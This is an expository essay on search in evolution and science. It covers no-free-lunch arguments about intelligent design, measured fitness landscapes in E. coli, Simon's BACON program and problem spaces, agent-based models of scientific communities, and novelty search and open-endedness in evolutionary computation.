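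### No free lunch and the argument for design

According to the no-free-lunch theorems from machine learning, every search method does only as well as random guessing when performance is averaged over all possible landscapes. For example, suppose there are three genotypes, each either fit or unfit, which makes eight possible landscapes. If a search tests the first genotype and finds it fit, four landscapes remain, and each untested genotype is fit in exactly two of them. The result therefore doesn't help in choosing which genotype to test next. The same holds for larger spaces when every landscape counts equally.

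William Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the claim that living things show the work of a designer. According to Wilke, Dembski's book *No Free Lunch* used the theorems to argue that evolution cannot beat random search. The main reply is that evolution takes place only on biological landscapes, where neighbouring genomes tend to have similar fitness. Most of the landscapes the theorems average over have no such order.

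Dembski later developed a more general argument with Winston Ewert and Robert Marks, which Felsenstein and English describe and then answer in *Fitness surfaces and searches*. The argument counts any process that ends at some genotype as a search, and defines each search by the probabilities of its possible outcomes. Let p be the chance that a random draw hits a chosen target, and q the chance that a particular search hits it. Averaged over all possible searches, the chance of success is p. At most a fraction p/q of searches can succeed with probability q or higher, since otherwise the average would exceed p. For example, if the target occupies a millionth of the space, at most two searches in a million will hit it at least half the time. Dembski, Ewert and Marks call the logarithm of q/p "active information", which is about 19 bits for a search that succeeds half the time in this example.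 They imply that a designer supplied this information by choosing such an unusual search.

Felsenstein and English do not dispute the mathematics, but they point out that most of the searches in the average ignore fitness and some move towards lower fitness. Any process that favours fitter neighbours therefore belongs to a tiny minority. They imagine an organism with 1,000 bases that starts at a random sequence and moves to the fittest of its 3,000 neighbours if that neighbour is fitter. After one step, it is about 3,001 times as likely as a random draw to have reached the fittest sequence of all. Even on a landscape with random fitness values, English's simulated climbers typically reached peaks higher than 99.98 per cent of all points. Fitness differences between organisms are enough to produce this advantage without anyone choosing the search.

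Felsenstein and English add that physics makes real landscapes smoother than random ones, because distant parts of a system usually interact weakly. For instance, two harmful mutations will usually do more harm together than either does alone. They leave the question of why physics is like this to cosmologists. They also deny that evolution is a search for a target in Dembski's sense, since a species can flourish without reaching its fittest possible genotype. Evolution could still be called a search without a target.

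The chemistry of RNA folding also gives the space of genomes some order, because many sequences fold into the same shape, and mutations that preserve the shape link these sequences into groups. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, assign a random fitness to each shape and calculate how often a group forms a peak. A group that borders n other shapes is a peak only when its own shape is the fittest of the n + 1, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). A group that borders 99 other shapes has a 1 per cent chance of being a peak. A population can also drift through such a group without losing fitness until it reaches a fitter shape.

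The rules of chemistry affect the outcome of evolution's search. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* reports simulations in which more than 80 per cent of populations on average reached the highest fitness under RNA's normal pairing rules, but fewer did so under most of the alternative rules.

### Two measured landscapes

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues measured a fitness landscape directly in the bacterium *E. coli*. They edited nine bases, which encode three amino acids, in the gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. This produced almost all of the 4^9 = 262,144 possible variants. They then grew the bacteria together in a low dose of the antibiotic, in six parallel cultures, and sequenced the DNA before and after to see which variants had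 become more common. They obtained a fitness value for 99.7 per cent of the variants. Of these, 18,029, or about 7 per cent, made a working enzyme.

The landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as a random landscape would have, and only 74 of them were high. In simulations of a million populations that started from randomly chosen variants and moved uphill by single mutations, 76.5 per cent reached a high peak, in 5.6 mutations on average. When the simulations also included competition between mutants within a population, 73.1 per cent did. High peaks were easy to reach because uphill paths led to a typical one from 69 per cent of the landscape. A typical low peak was accessible from only 28 variants.

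The share of shortest paths to a high peak that go uphill all the way falls from 86 per cent at two mutations away to 39 per cent at four and 1 per cent at nine. But nine mutations can occur in up to 362,880 different orders, so even 1 per cent can leave thousands of paths. Nearly all the high peaks can also be reached from the same variants, because these peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids at a key position. Populations that started from the same variant reached about 30 different high peaks on average, so their final genotype depended heavily on chance, even though most became resistant.

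The 76.5 per cent figure excludes almost half of the possible variants, mostly ones that do not work and have no working neighbour. A population starting from one of those would have no fitter neighbour to move to, as in the model of Chatterjee and colleagues. The experiment is therefore good evidence that evolution can improve an enzyme that works or nearly works, but not that it could find a working enzyme from a distant starting point.

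In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024) studied a stretch of DNA where the protein TetR binds to switch off a gene. They varied eight bases of this binding site, which gives 65,536 possible sequences, and placed each version next to a gene for a green fluorescent protein. The stronger the binding, the dimmer the cell, so they could sort the cells by brightness and sequence the DNA in each group. They used only the roughly 27 per cent of versions that had enough data.

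| | DHFR gene | TetR binding site |
|---|---|---|
| Bases varied | 9 | 8 |
| Possible sequences | 262,144 | 65,536 |
| Sequences in the landscape | 135,178 | 17,765 |
| What the height represents | Growth in the antibiotic | Strength of repression |
| Peaks | 514 | 2,092 |
| High peaks | 74 | 58 |
| Simulated populations reaching a high peak | 76.5% | About 20% |

Only 58 of the TetR peaks were stronger than the natural binding site, but about 20 per cent of simulated populations reached one of them, compared with the 3 per cent we would expect if every peak were equally likely. Most populations still stopped at a weaker peak. The percentages for the two landscapes are not strictly comparable, because a "high" peak in the DHFR study had to be much fitter than the natural gene, while a TetR peak only had to be stronger than the natural site.

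Missing data probably exaggerate the ruggedness of the TetR landscape. On average, Westmann and colleagues had measurements for only a third of each sequence's neighbours, so a sequence could look like a peak because its stronger neighbours were missing. On a complete random landscape with 24 neighbours for each sequence, about 1 in 25 sequences would be a peak. When the researchers shuffled their measurements over the incomplete map, more than 1 in 7 sequences were peaks. The actual landscape had about a quarter fewer peaks than the shuffled ones, so it had some order. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports similar numbers of peaks, between 2,154 and 2,453 each, for the binding sites of three other proteins.

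Both experiments are evidence against the assumption that many peaks must trap most populations on poor ones. They also show that the simple reply to Dembski, that real landscapes are smooth, needs refining. Judged by its number of peaks, the DHFR landscape looks almost random, but it is easy to climb because of how its uphill paths are arranged.

### From short sequences to whole organisms

Nine bases make up about 1/500,000 of an *E. coli* genome. Papkou and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of target limits how far their results generalise, and they expect that parts of an enzyme that interact more strongly may be harder to improve. Nobody can measure a whole genome this way, because even 30 bases have about 10^18 possible sequences. Claims about whole organisms therefore have to rest on models or small samples.

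Laboratory landscapes are also measured in a fixed environment. Li and colleagues describe "seascapes", in which peaks and paths move as temperature or drug concentration changes. For example, some of the high DHFR peaks contain mutations that protect against a modified form of trimethoprim, while others contain a mutation that does not. Changing the drug would therefore alter which paths lead uphill. The TetR landscape depends on the further assumption that stronger repression means higher fitness. Westmann and colleagues point out that this can fail when the antibiotic tetracycline is constantly present, because the bacteria then need the gene that TetR switches off.

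The space itself can change over longer periods, because K^L describes sequences of a fixed length and genomes gain and lose DNA. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* reports that animal genomes are about twice as large as those of their ancestors, and that many animal proteins contain new parts or new arrangements of old ones. A biologist could define a larger space that includes longer genomes, though Kauffman and others object that nobody could specify in advance the functions those sequences might acquire. Even in that space, environments and populations would change along a route from a single-celled ancestor to an animal, and no experiment has mapped the fitness of the genomes along it.

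## The view that science searches a space of possible theories

Natural selection works without anyone knowing what a good genome looks like, but scientists usually set out to find something. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is. People who already know the answer have nothing to look for, and people who don't know it could not recognise it. Plato's solution was that learning is remembering, because the soul knew the answers before birth.

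The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi revived the puzzle in the 1960s. According to *Tacit Knowing in Plato's Meno* (Simpson, 2026), Polanyi saw Plato's theory as an early hint of tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words. Scientists follow hunches and half-noticed clues, and their search is "guided throughout by feelings of a deepening coherence".

Herbert Simon proposed a simpler answer to the puzzle in a discussion of the Meno paradox (Simon 1977, *Discussion*). He argued that a person can know how to check a solution before finding it. Few people know which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 and 97 do. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, also argued that Polanyi's version of the puzzle can be answered without appealing to tacit knowledge.

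Simon's answer works wherever a test exists. But Polanyi was also asking how scientists recognise a good problem, and a test for solutions doesn't help with that. A chemist can check whether a proposed structure fits an X-ray photograph, but can't use that check to decide whether the photograph is worth explaining.

### Problem spaces and heuristics

Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell described thinking as search through a "problem space", which consists of possible states, operators that turn one state into another, and a goal test for whether a state is a solution. Suppose someone has a tap, a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug, and wants exactly 4 litres of water. A state is the amount of water in each jug. The operators are filling a jug, emptying it, and pouring from one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The goal test is whether either jug holds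 4 litres. One solution takes six moves: fill the large jug, pour from it into the small one, empty the small one, pour the remaining 2 litres into it, refill the large jug, and top up the small one from the large one. This leaves 4 litres in the large jug.

Most problems have far too many sequences of moves for anyone to try them all. A problem with ten options at each of ten steps has 10 billion sequences. Newell and Simon use "heuristic" to mean a rule of thumb that picks out promising moves without guaranteeing success. A heuristic that leaves two options at each step cuts the number to 1,024.

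Heuristics can also mislead. Someone who accepts only moves that bring a jug closer to 4 litres will fill the large jug and then get stuck, because no next move gets closer. A population on a low fitness peak is stuck in a similar way, but a person, unlike a population, can notice the problem and deliberately take a step that looks worse.

Simon believed that scientific discovery works the same way as solving such puzzles. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, he wrote that if scientists are problem solvers, "we can dispense with a theory of scientific discovery", because discovery uses only ordinary problem-solving processes. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, he complained that people keep retelling the stories of Kekulé's benzene ring and Archimedes' bath, and resent attempts to explain discovery by normal thinking. Campbell stressed blind trials, while Simon put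 more weight on the heuristics that make some steps much more likely to succeed than others.

### How BACON found Kepler's third law

Simon, Pat Langley and their colleagues tested this idea by writing programs that rediscovered known laws. They named the best-known series BACON, after the philosopher Francis Bacon. The laws it rediscovered include Kepler's third law, which Johannes Kepler published in 1619. This law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit the Sun, P.

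The simplest version of BACON used three heuristics:

- If a quantity has the same value in every case, propose that it is a law.
- If two quantities increase together, calculate their ratio.
- If one quantity increases as another decreases, calculate their product.

The table applies them to modern figures for the six planets Kepler knew, with distances in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun and periods in years.

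| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.324 | 3.088 | 1.000 |

1. D and P increase together, so the program calculates their ratio, D/P.
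2. D/P is not constant, but it decreases as D increases. The program multiplies the two and gets D²/P.
3. D²/P is not constant either, but it increases as D/P decreases. The program multiplies these two and gets D³/P².
4. D³/P² is almost the same for every planet, so the program proposes that it is constant.

The program also has to ignore dead ends. After the second step, it could detect that D²/P and D increase together, but their ratio is D/P, which it already has. The programmers must also decide how much variation still counts as constant. The program accepts the last column with a tolerance of 1 per cent but would reject it with a tolerance of 0.1 per cent, partly because Mercury's figures are rounded. One published demonstration avoided this difficulty by using three invented planets that obeyed the law exactly.

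*Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a later version that could treat a law found at one level as data for the next. This helps with finding the ideal gas law, which BACON.3 also rediscovered. At a fixed temperature, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is constant. A program can compare the constants from several temperatures and find that they rise in proportion to temperature. BACON.3 could also identify irrelevant variables and ignore them.

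BACON can get from two columns of numbers to Kepler's law with a few simple rules, but this does not show that people find laws the same way. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon looked for evidence that they do. They gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what the numbers measured. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close. Records of their thinking showed that they mostly tried out different mathematical functions, using heuristics similar to BACON's. Ordinary people can therefore do part of what Kepler did, at least when someone else has prepared the figures.

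### Who chose the variables?

Kepler had to work out which two quantities to compare. Astronomers observe where planets appear in the sky, and a planet's average distance from the Sun is useful only to someone who already believes that planets go around it. Kepler also spent years on other ideas, including a scheme that spaced the planets' orbits by fitting cubes, pyramids and other regular solids between them.

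Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, used BACON as one of their main examples of a general fault in artificial intelligence. They argued that turning a confusing mass of information into a useful representation is a central part of thinking, and that researchers skipped it by writing the representations themselves. On this view, the programmers did much of the work of discovery when they gave BACON distances and periods.

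Adding irrelevant columns to the table would not fully answer the objection. If it also listed each planet's brightness, colour and number of moons, a program such as BACON.3 might still find the right pair, since five quantities make only ten pairs. But it would be searching only among quantities that a person had already thought worth recording, and it could not switch from measuring planets from the Earth to measuring them from the Sun.

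Chalmers and colleagues rejected in advance one possible defense of BACON, that a separate process could prepare its data. They held that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle, because a person's idea of what matters changes as they work on a problem. Kepler's case gives this some support, since his theories about the Sun affected which distances he tried to calculate.

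### Searching for hypotheses and experiments

BACON was also given its data, so it did not have to decide what to observe. The psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar studied people who had to make that decision. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), they describe scientific reasoning as a search through two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Klahr explains that each space has its own knowledge, operators and heuristics, and that further operators connect the two.

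Their participants used BigTrak, a toy vehicle that carries out a list of typed commands, and had to work out what its repeat key did. Suppose someone types "forward, left, fire, repeat 2". Three hypotheses predict different results:

| What "repeat 2" might mean | What BigTrak does after "forward, left, fire" |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last command twice | Fire, fire |
| Repeat the last two commands once | Left, fire |
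| Repeat the whole program twice | Forward, left, fire, forward, left, fire |

The key repeats the last two commands once, although people tend to expect the number to set how many times something is repeated. The choice of experiment matters as much as the choice of hypothesis. If the participant types "repeat 1" instead, the first two hypotheses both predict a single "fire", so the result cannot distinguish between them.

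Nearly all the adults worked out the rule, while 90 per cent of children given the task failed. The children often stuck to their first way of thinking about the key and did not check new hypotheses against earlier results. In a second study, Klahr and Dunbar asked ten adults to list every hypothesis they could think of before running any experiments. Those who had not thought of the correct rule discovered it only by generalising from what BigTrak did.

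This fits poorly with Popper's view that observations cannot supply theories. The experiments clearly influenced which generalisations people made, even if a follower of Popper could call each one a fresh guess. The task was much easier than most science, because participants knew that the key followed a fixed rule, that the rule involved commands and a number, and that a trial would take only a few seconds.

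In *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, Schunn and Klahr (1995) added two more spaces, one of ways to represent data and one of types of experiment. They worked at Carnegie Mellon, Simon's university. Simon's side could use their proposal to reply to Chalmers and colleagues that scientists also search for the right variables, and that BACON did not model that search.

The reply does not settle the dispute, because a search for representations needs its own candidates, operators and test, and a programmer who supplies these has again made some of the important choices. Simon's side could accept this and say that people also begin with some representations, which they get from perception and education. The remaining disagreement is over whether a fixed set of operators could have produced an idea such as measuring from the Sun, or whether somebody could write down the right operators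 only after Kepler and Copernicus had shown what they were.

### Scientists on a landscape

When scientists search, one group's results affect what others try. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, adapted Sewall Wright's fitness landscape to study this. Their landscape represents a single research topic. Each location is an approach, meaning a combination of a question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. The location's height is the significance of what scientists would learn by using that approach.

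Weisberg and Muldoon were more interested in topics where one result leads to another than in races for a single answer, such as the race to find the structure of DNA. For example, after one group of chemists made artificial DNA bases, a second group built them into a strand of DNA and a third calculated the strand's electronic properties, but none of these results ended research on the topic.

Their simulated landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares, or 10,201 approaches, with two hills on an otherwise flat plain. The simulated scientists start on the plain, cannot see the hills from a distance, and move one square at a time. They follow one of three rules:

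- Controls ignore everyone else. They keep going while the ground rises and turn back when it falls.
- Followers prefer neighbouring squares that someone has already visited, if those squares are more significant than their own.
- Mavericks prefer neighbouring squares that nobody has visited, and turn back if they start going downhill.

Mavericks did far better than the others. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 of 100 runs, while ten followers never did. After 200 turns each, 400 mavericks had explored 90 per cent of the significant approaches. A group of 400 followers never got beyond about 17 per cent, but adding ten mavericks raised the share explored to 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers. They suggested that the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks, assuming that being a maverick requires more resources.

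### Errors in the simulation

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson became suspicious in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) when very crude strategies beat the controls. Ten simulated scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, found both peaks in an average of 249 cycles, compared with the 6,075 that Weisberg and Muldoon had reported for ten controls.

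The result came from faults in the computer code. On the plain, the controls stood still 98 per cent of the time instead of walking on. The followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was more significant than their own, but the code also let them move to one that was equally significant. Every square on the plain has a significance of zero, so a lone follower took one step, detected the square it had just left, and moved back and forth between the two forever.

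Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and reran the simulations. The averages below include only the runs in which ten scientists of the same kind found both peaks.

| | Runs that found both peaks, original | Average cycles, original | Runs that found both peaks, corrected | Average cycles, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
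| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

Once the followers were corrected, the mavericks lost their advantage and no longer helped followers explore. One hundred corrected followers explored 23 per cent of the significant approaches on their own and 21 per cent when 50 mavericks joined them, so the mavericks added only what they explored themselves. In the original simulation, they had probably helped by freeing followers from a loop that should not have existed.

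Mavericks also did worse in the new simulations than in the old ones, although Alexander and colleagues reported errors only in the other two rules. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* describes a replication in another programming language. It matched the original results, but small changes to the scientists' rules could make a large difference. A replication can confirm what a set of rules produces without showing that the modellers intended those rules or that real scientists follow them.

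Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected to the rules themselves. Even if Weisberg and Muldoon were right about the mavericks' advantage, their figures implied that everyone should be a maverick. Followers also spent much of their time repeating other people's work, which earned nothing in the model. Thoma replaced followers with "extractors", who work close to the best existing results without repeating them, and mavericks with "explorers", who stay as far as possible from what others have done.

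The result depended on how far scientists could see and move. When they could move only one square, all-explorer groups did best for most of the simulation. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had discovered 15 per cent of the total significance, compared with 8 per cent for an equal mix of explorers and extractors. With a range of three squares or more, mixed groups did best because extractors could notice a successful explorer and follow. When scientists could move anywhere, mixed groups still had an advantage, but progress slowed because the extractors neglected the lower hill once someone had found the higher one.

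Thoma also found that at a range of ten squares, extractors were more than four times as productive as explorers. A scientist who cared only about making significant discoveries would therefore choose to be an extractor, even though the community needs some explorers. Thoma suggests that fame and grants for novel work may offset this disadvantage of exploring.

### What follows when the modeller builds the landscape

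Papkou and colleagues measured their DHFR landscape in the laboratory, but nobody has done anything similar for a research topic. Weisberg and Muldoon gave their model landscape two smooth hills because they thought good approaches tend to cluster, which is plausible but untested. They also fixed the significance of every approach in advance, so it stayed the same however many times scientists visited that approach.

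Alexander and colleagues showed that whether copying helps scientists depends on the shape of the landscape. They replaced the grid with a list of 96 propositions that each scientist accepts or rejects, where the value of each choice depends on the scientist's other beliefs. In one version, these values were random. Scientists who copied any change that had helped a colleague did no better overall than scientists who worked alone, since a belief that fits one person's other beliefs may not fit another's. In a second version, a belief was worth more if it agreed with neighbouring beliefs on the list. Copying then reduced the average time needed from 995 steps to 253 when each belief interacted with eight others.

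As with the no-free-lunch theorems, no strategy is best on every landscape. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended the grid model and found that diversity and learning from others helped only when the problems were hard enough. A science minister deciding how many mavericks to fund would first need to know what kind of landscape a field has, which is usually what the research is meant to find out.

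The models are still useful for checking arguments. The simulations show that the claim that a mixture of bold and cautious scientists is best, which many people find obvious, depends on further assumptions about how far scientists can see and how hard their problems are. In *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, Šešelja regards most models of this kind as theoretical abstractions with a mainly exploratory role. They can identify a possible cause of scientific progress, but historical or experimental evidence has to show whether it operated in a particular case.

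Some modellers have begun to add such evidence. *A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities* (2019) describes a model of research funding that combines an epistemic landscape with publication data and studies of peer review. Publication data can make the explored part of a landscape more realistic, but they don't cover untried approaches. The simulations also cannot test whether science is a search through a space of possibilities, because they assume that it is. For example, the simulated scientists in Weisberg and Muldoon's model can discover which of the 10,201 approaches are significant, but they cannot add new ones.

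## The view that both search without a fixed goal

Someone who only moves closer to the goal cannot solve the water-jug puzzle. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that the same is true of most ambitious searches. They compare such searches to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push your fingers together, which seems to trap them more firmly.

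Lehman and Stanley call the candidates on the way to a goal stepping stones. An objective helps only if these score better than candidates that lead nowhere. They call a problem "deceptive" if following the score is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they add that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is as a guide. In a search for the shortest route, a slightly shorter route is often a good start, but a program that selects animals for fast walking would throw away the beginnings of a wing. Since nobody knows in advance which stepping stones will matter, they propose keeping whatever is new and building on that.

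### How novelty search works

Their algorithm, novelty search, evolves a population of candidates in the usual way but replaces the objective with a measure of how unusual each candidate's behaviour is. In their experiments, the candidates are small neural networks that control a simulated robot. The program repeats five steps:

1. It runs each candidate and describes its behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, these might be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
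2. It measures the distance between this behaviour and those of the rest of the population and of an archive of earlier candidates.
3. It averages the distances to the k nearest behaviours. The novelty of a behaviour x is ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs from 1 to k.
4. It adds the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. It produces the next generation by varying the candidates with the highest novelty.

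Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 9 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 3 metres is 1 and 2 metres from its nearest neighbours, so it scores 1.5. One that stops at 6 metres scores 3.5. Once that robot is in the archive, the next one to stop at 6 metres scores only 1.5.

*Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) describes novelty search as maximising a score on a landscape that keeps changing. The formula for the score is fixed in advance, so novelty search has a measure of success, but it has no fixed goal because any behaviour becomes less novel as others repeat it.

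Lehman and Stanley expect the search to move from simple behaviours to complex ones. A two-legged robot can fall over in a limited number of easy ways, and once it has tried them, it has to stay upright for longer to do something new. Lehman and Stanley strengthen this tendency by starting with very small networks and letting mutations add connections.

### The maze and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with an otherwise identical program that scored robots on an objective. In the maze, robots scored higher the closer they finished to the exit, so those stuck in dead ends near it scored well. In the walking task, robots scored higher the farther they got in 15 simulated seconds.

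| | Novelty search | Search for the objective | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Easier maze, average trials needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Harder maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Walking, average distance | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | – |
| Walking, best distance | 13.7 m | 6.8 m | – |

In the harder maze, selecting robots for getting closer to the exit worked no better than selecting them at random. In the walking task, more than 40 per cent of the runs that selected for distance settled on robots that took fewer than four steps before falling, while 80 per cent of the novelty runs found a repeating gait.

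Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, so the maze results do not show how often real problems are deceptive. The walking task is better evidence on that point because it was already a standard test. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" in general, and note that it does not tend to refine a solution once it has found one.

### Who chooses the behaviours?

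Critics object that novelty search works only when the space of behaviours is small or well chosen. Lehman and Stanley found some support for this themselves. When they removed two outer walls from the harder maze, robots could earn high scores by stopping at new places in the empty area outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, although the search for the exit solved it in only 2.

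*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a similar failure in a task where robots had to share a charging station to survive. When the researchers added details such as average movement to the description of behaviour, the search could find endless variety in those details without any robot surviving, and it often failed.

The success of novelty search also depends on how behavior is described, not only on the size of the space. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times instead of once, which gave a space of 400 dimensions, and novelty search still solved the enclosed maze about as quickly. But when they described each robot only by its final distance from the exit, the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze then counted as the same if they were equally far from the exit, so the program could overlook useful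 stepping stones.

A good description of behaviour therefore has to separate the stepping stones from everything else, and someone who doesn't know what the stepping stones are can't be sure that it does. In the maze, the goal was a place, and the researchers described behaviour by place. The program had no information about where the exit was, but its designers had specified which differences mattered. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that even comparing two descriptions is difficult. A researcher can ask which one leads to more diverse behaviour, but measuring diversity requires one of the two descriptions or a third.

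Novelty search has one advantage that doesn't depend on the task. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux and Laflaquière (2020) found that novelty search favours candidates whose descendants move easily through the space of behaviours, even when that space has limits. These lineages are better able to find something new or to cope when conditions change.

### Pictures that nobody set out to find

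Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and his students opened in 2007, let people evolve pictures without describing behaviour in numbers. A user saw 15 pictures, chose the most appealing ones, and received variations on them. Each picture came from a small network that calculated the colour of every point from its position. As users kept choosing, mutations made the networks larger and the pictures more elaborate.

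Picbreeder users could publish a picture for anyone else to continue evolving, which the site called branching. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that users had published over 7,500 pictures by August 2010. A typical session lasted about 20 generations, but the average published picture had evolved over about 151, because most users started from other people's work. The pictures included recognisable faces, animals and landscapes. Stanley was evolving an alien face when it turned into a race car, according to an article carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers.

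The site's records partly fit the stepping-stone argument. Most of the top-rated pictures descended from pictures that were not top-rated, so deleting the less popular ones would have removed many useful ancestors. But top-rated pictures were also about four times as likely as the average picture to have top-rated offspring, so quality was some guide to where to look next. The number of generations behind a picture had almost no relation to its rating. A single user had published more than 2,500 of the pictures, so the archive reflects one person's taste more than one would expect of a community archive.

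In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether a program could find some of these pictures again when given them as objectives. They used Picbreeder's software but replaced the users' choices with a score for resemblance to the target picture. Each run had a population of 150 instead of 15, and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

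| Target picture | Runs that reached it | Average generations in those runs | Generations on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – | 74 |

The ancestors of the skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. They would have scored too low on resemblance to a skull to be selected, and Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure would have given them even lower scores.

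This is good evidence that resemblance can be a poor guide, but the comparison is uneven because the program had to reproduce one particular picture, while Picbreeder's users only had to find something they liked. Woolley and Stanley concede that a person who tried to evolve the same skull from scratch would also almost certainly fail. They did not test whether a search without an objective would find it again. An objective also does not have to measure resemblance. Simon's heuristics, for example, can favour a step because it makes later steps possible, although Lehman and Stanley would reply that for a distant goal nobody knows which steps do that.

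### From pictures to evolution and science

Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe evolution on Earth as a single run of an algorithm that invented all of nature. Flight and photosynthesis were not targets, and the organisms that led to them survived because they were already viable. *Open-endedness* groups science and art with evolution because people build on one another's ideas with no unified direction. Hughes and colleagues quote the computer scientist Jeff Clune, who has worked with both Stanley and Lehman, describing human discovery as "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets".

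Stanley and colleagues admit that novelty search alone is a poor model of either evolution or scientific research, because it soon stops producing interesting results. Later methods therefore combined novelty with quality. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) describes the simplest version, which adds a novelty score to a performance score, each weighted as the experimenter chooses. When Jean-Baptiste Mouret compared novelty alone with a combination of novelty and performance in the maze task, novelty alone still found solutions fastest, but the combination found more exact ones.

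"Quality diversity" algorithms look for the best example of each kind of behaviour. One of them, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into boxes according to what they do and keeps only the best performer in each box. A slow, hopping robot competes with other slow hoppers but not with fast runners. Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues used this method to evolve a large collection of gaits for a walking robot, so that the robot could switch to another gait after it was damaged. Quality diversity uses an objective only to compare similar candidates, so a new kind of candidate can survive while it is still bad at the task.

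These methods still search for solutions to a problem that someone has set. Evolution also produces new problems. Trees were one solution to the problem of survival, and they made it possible to live as a giraffe. POET, a program by Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley, imitates this by evolving obstacle courses along with the simulated robots that have to cross them. It sometimes moves a robot to a different course, and Hughes and colleagues report that robots eventually crossed courses that robots trained directly on them could not. But the programmers fixed the kinds of obstacle in advance, which limits how long such a system could keep producing anything new.

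### A definition of open-endedness

Lehman and Stanley defined open-endedness as the continual production of novelty. A screen of random noise would satisfy this definition, since it never shows the same picture twice. Hughes and colleagues exclude noise by requiring that an observer can also learn from what the system produces.

In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as pictures or papers. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts tries to predict a later one, number T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is, and E stands for its average over any chance in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

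- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stopped learning at any point would always have a harder artifact still to come.
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the earlier artifacts always makes a given later one easier to predict.

For example, suppose a student's loss equals the distance in papers from the last one the student read to the one they must predict. After ten papers, the loss is 10 for the twentieth paper and 20 for the thirtieth, so later papers are harder to predict. After fifteen papers, the loss for the twentieth falls to 5, so reading more papers makes the same paper easier to predict.

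Random noise fails the test. An observer can learn how often each shade appears on a noisy television screen, but after that every picture is as unpredictable as the last. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the observer does see new things, but having seen the earlier kinds doesn't help predict the next one.

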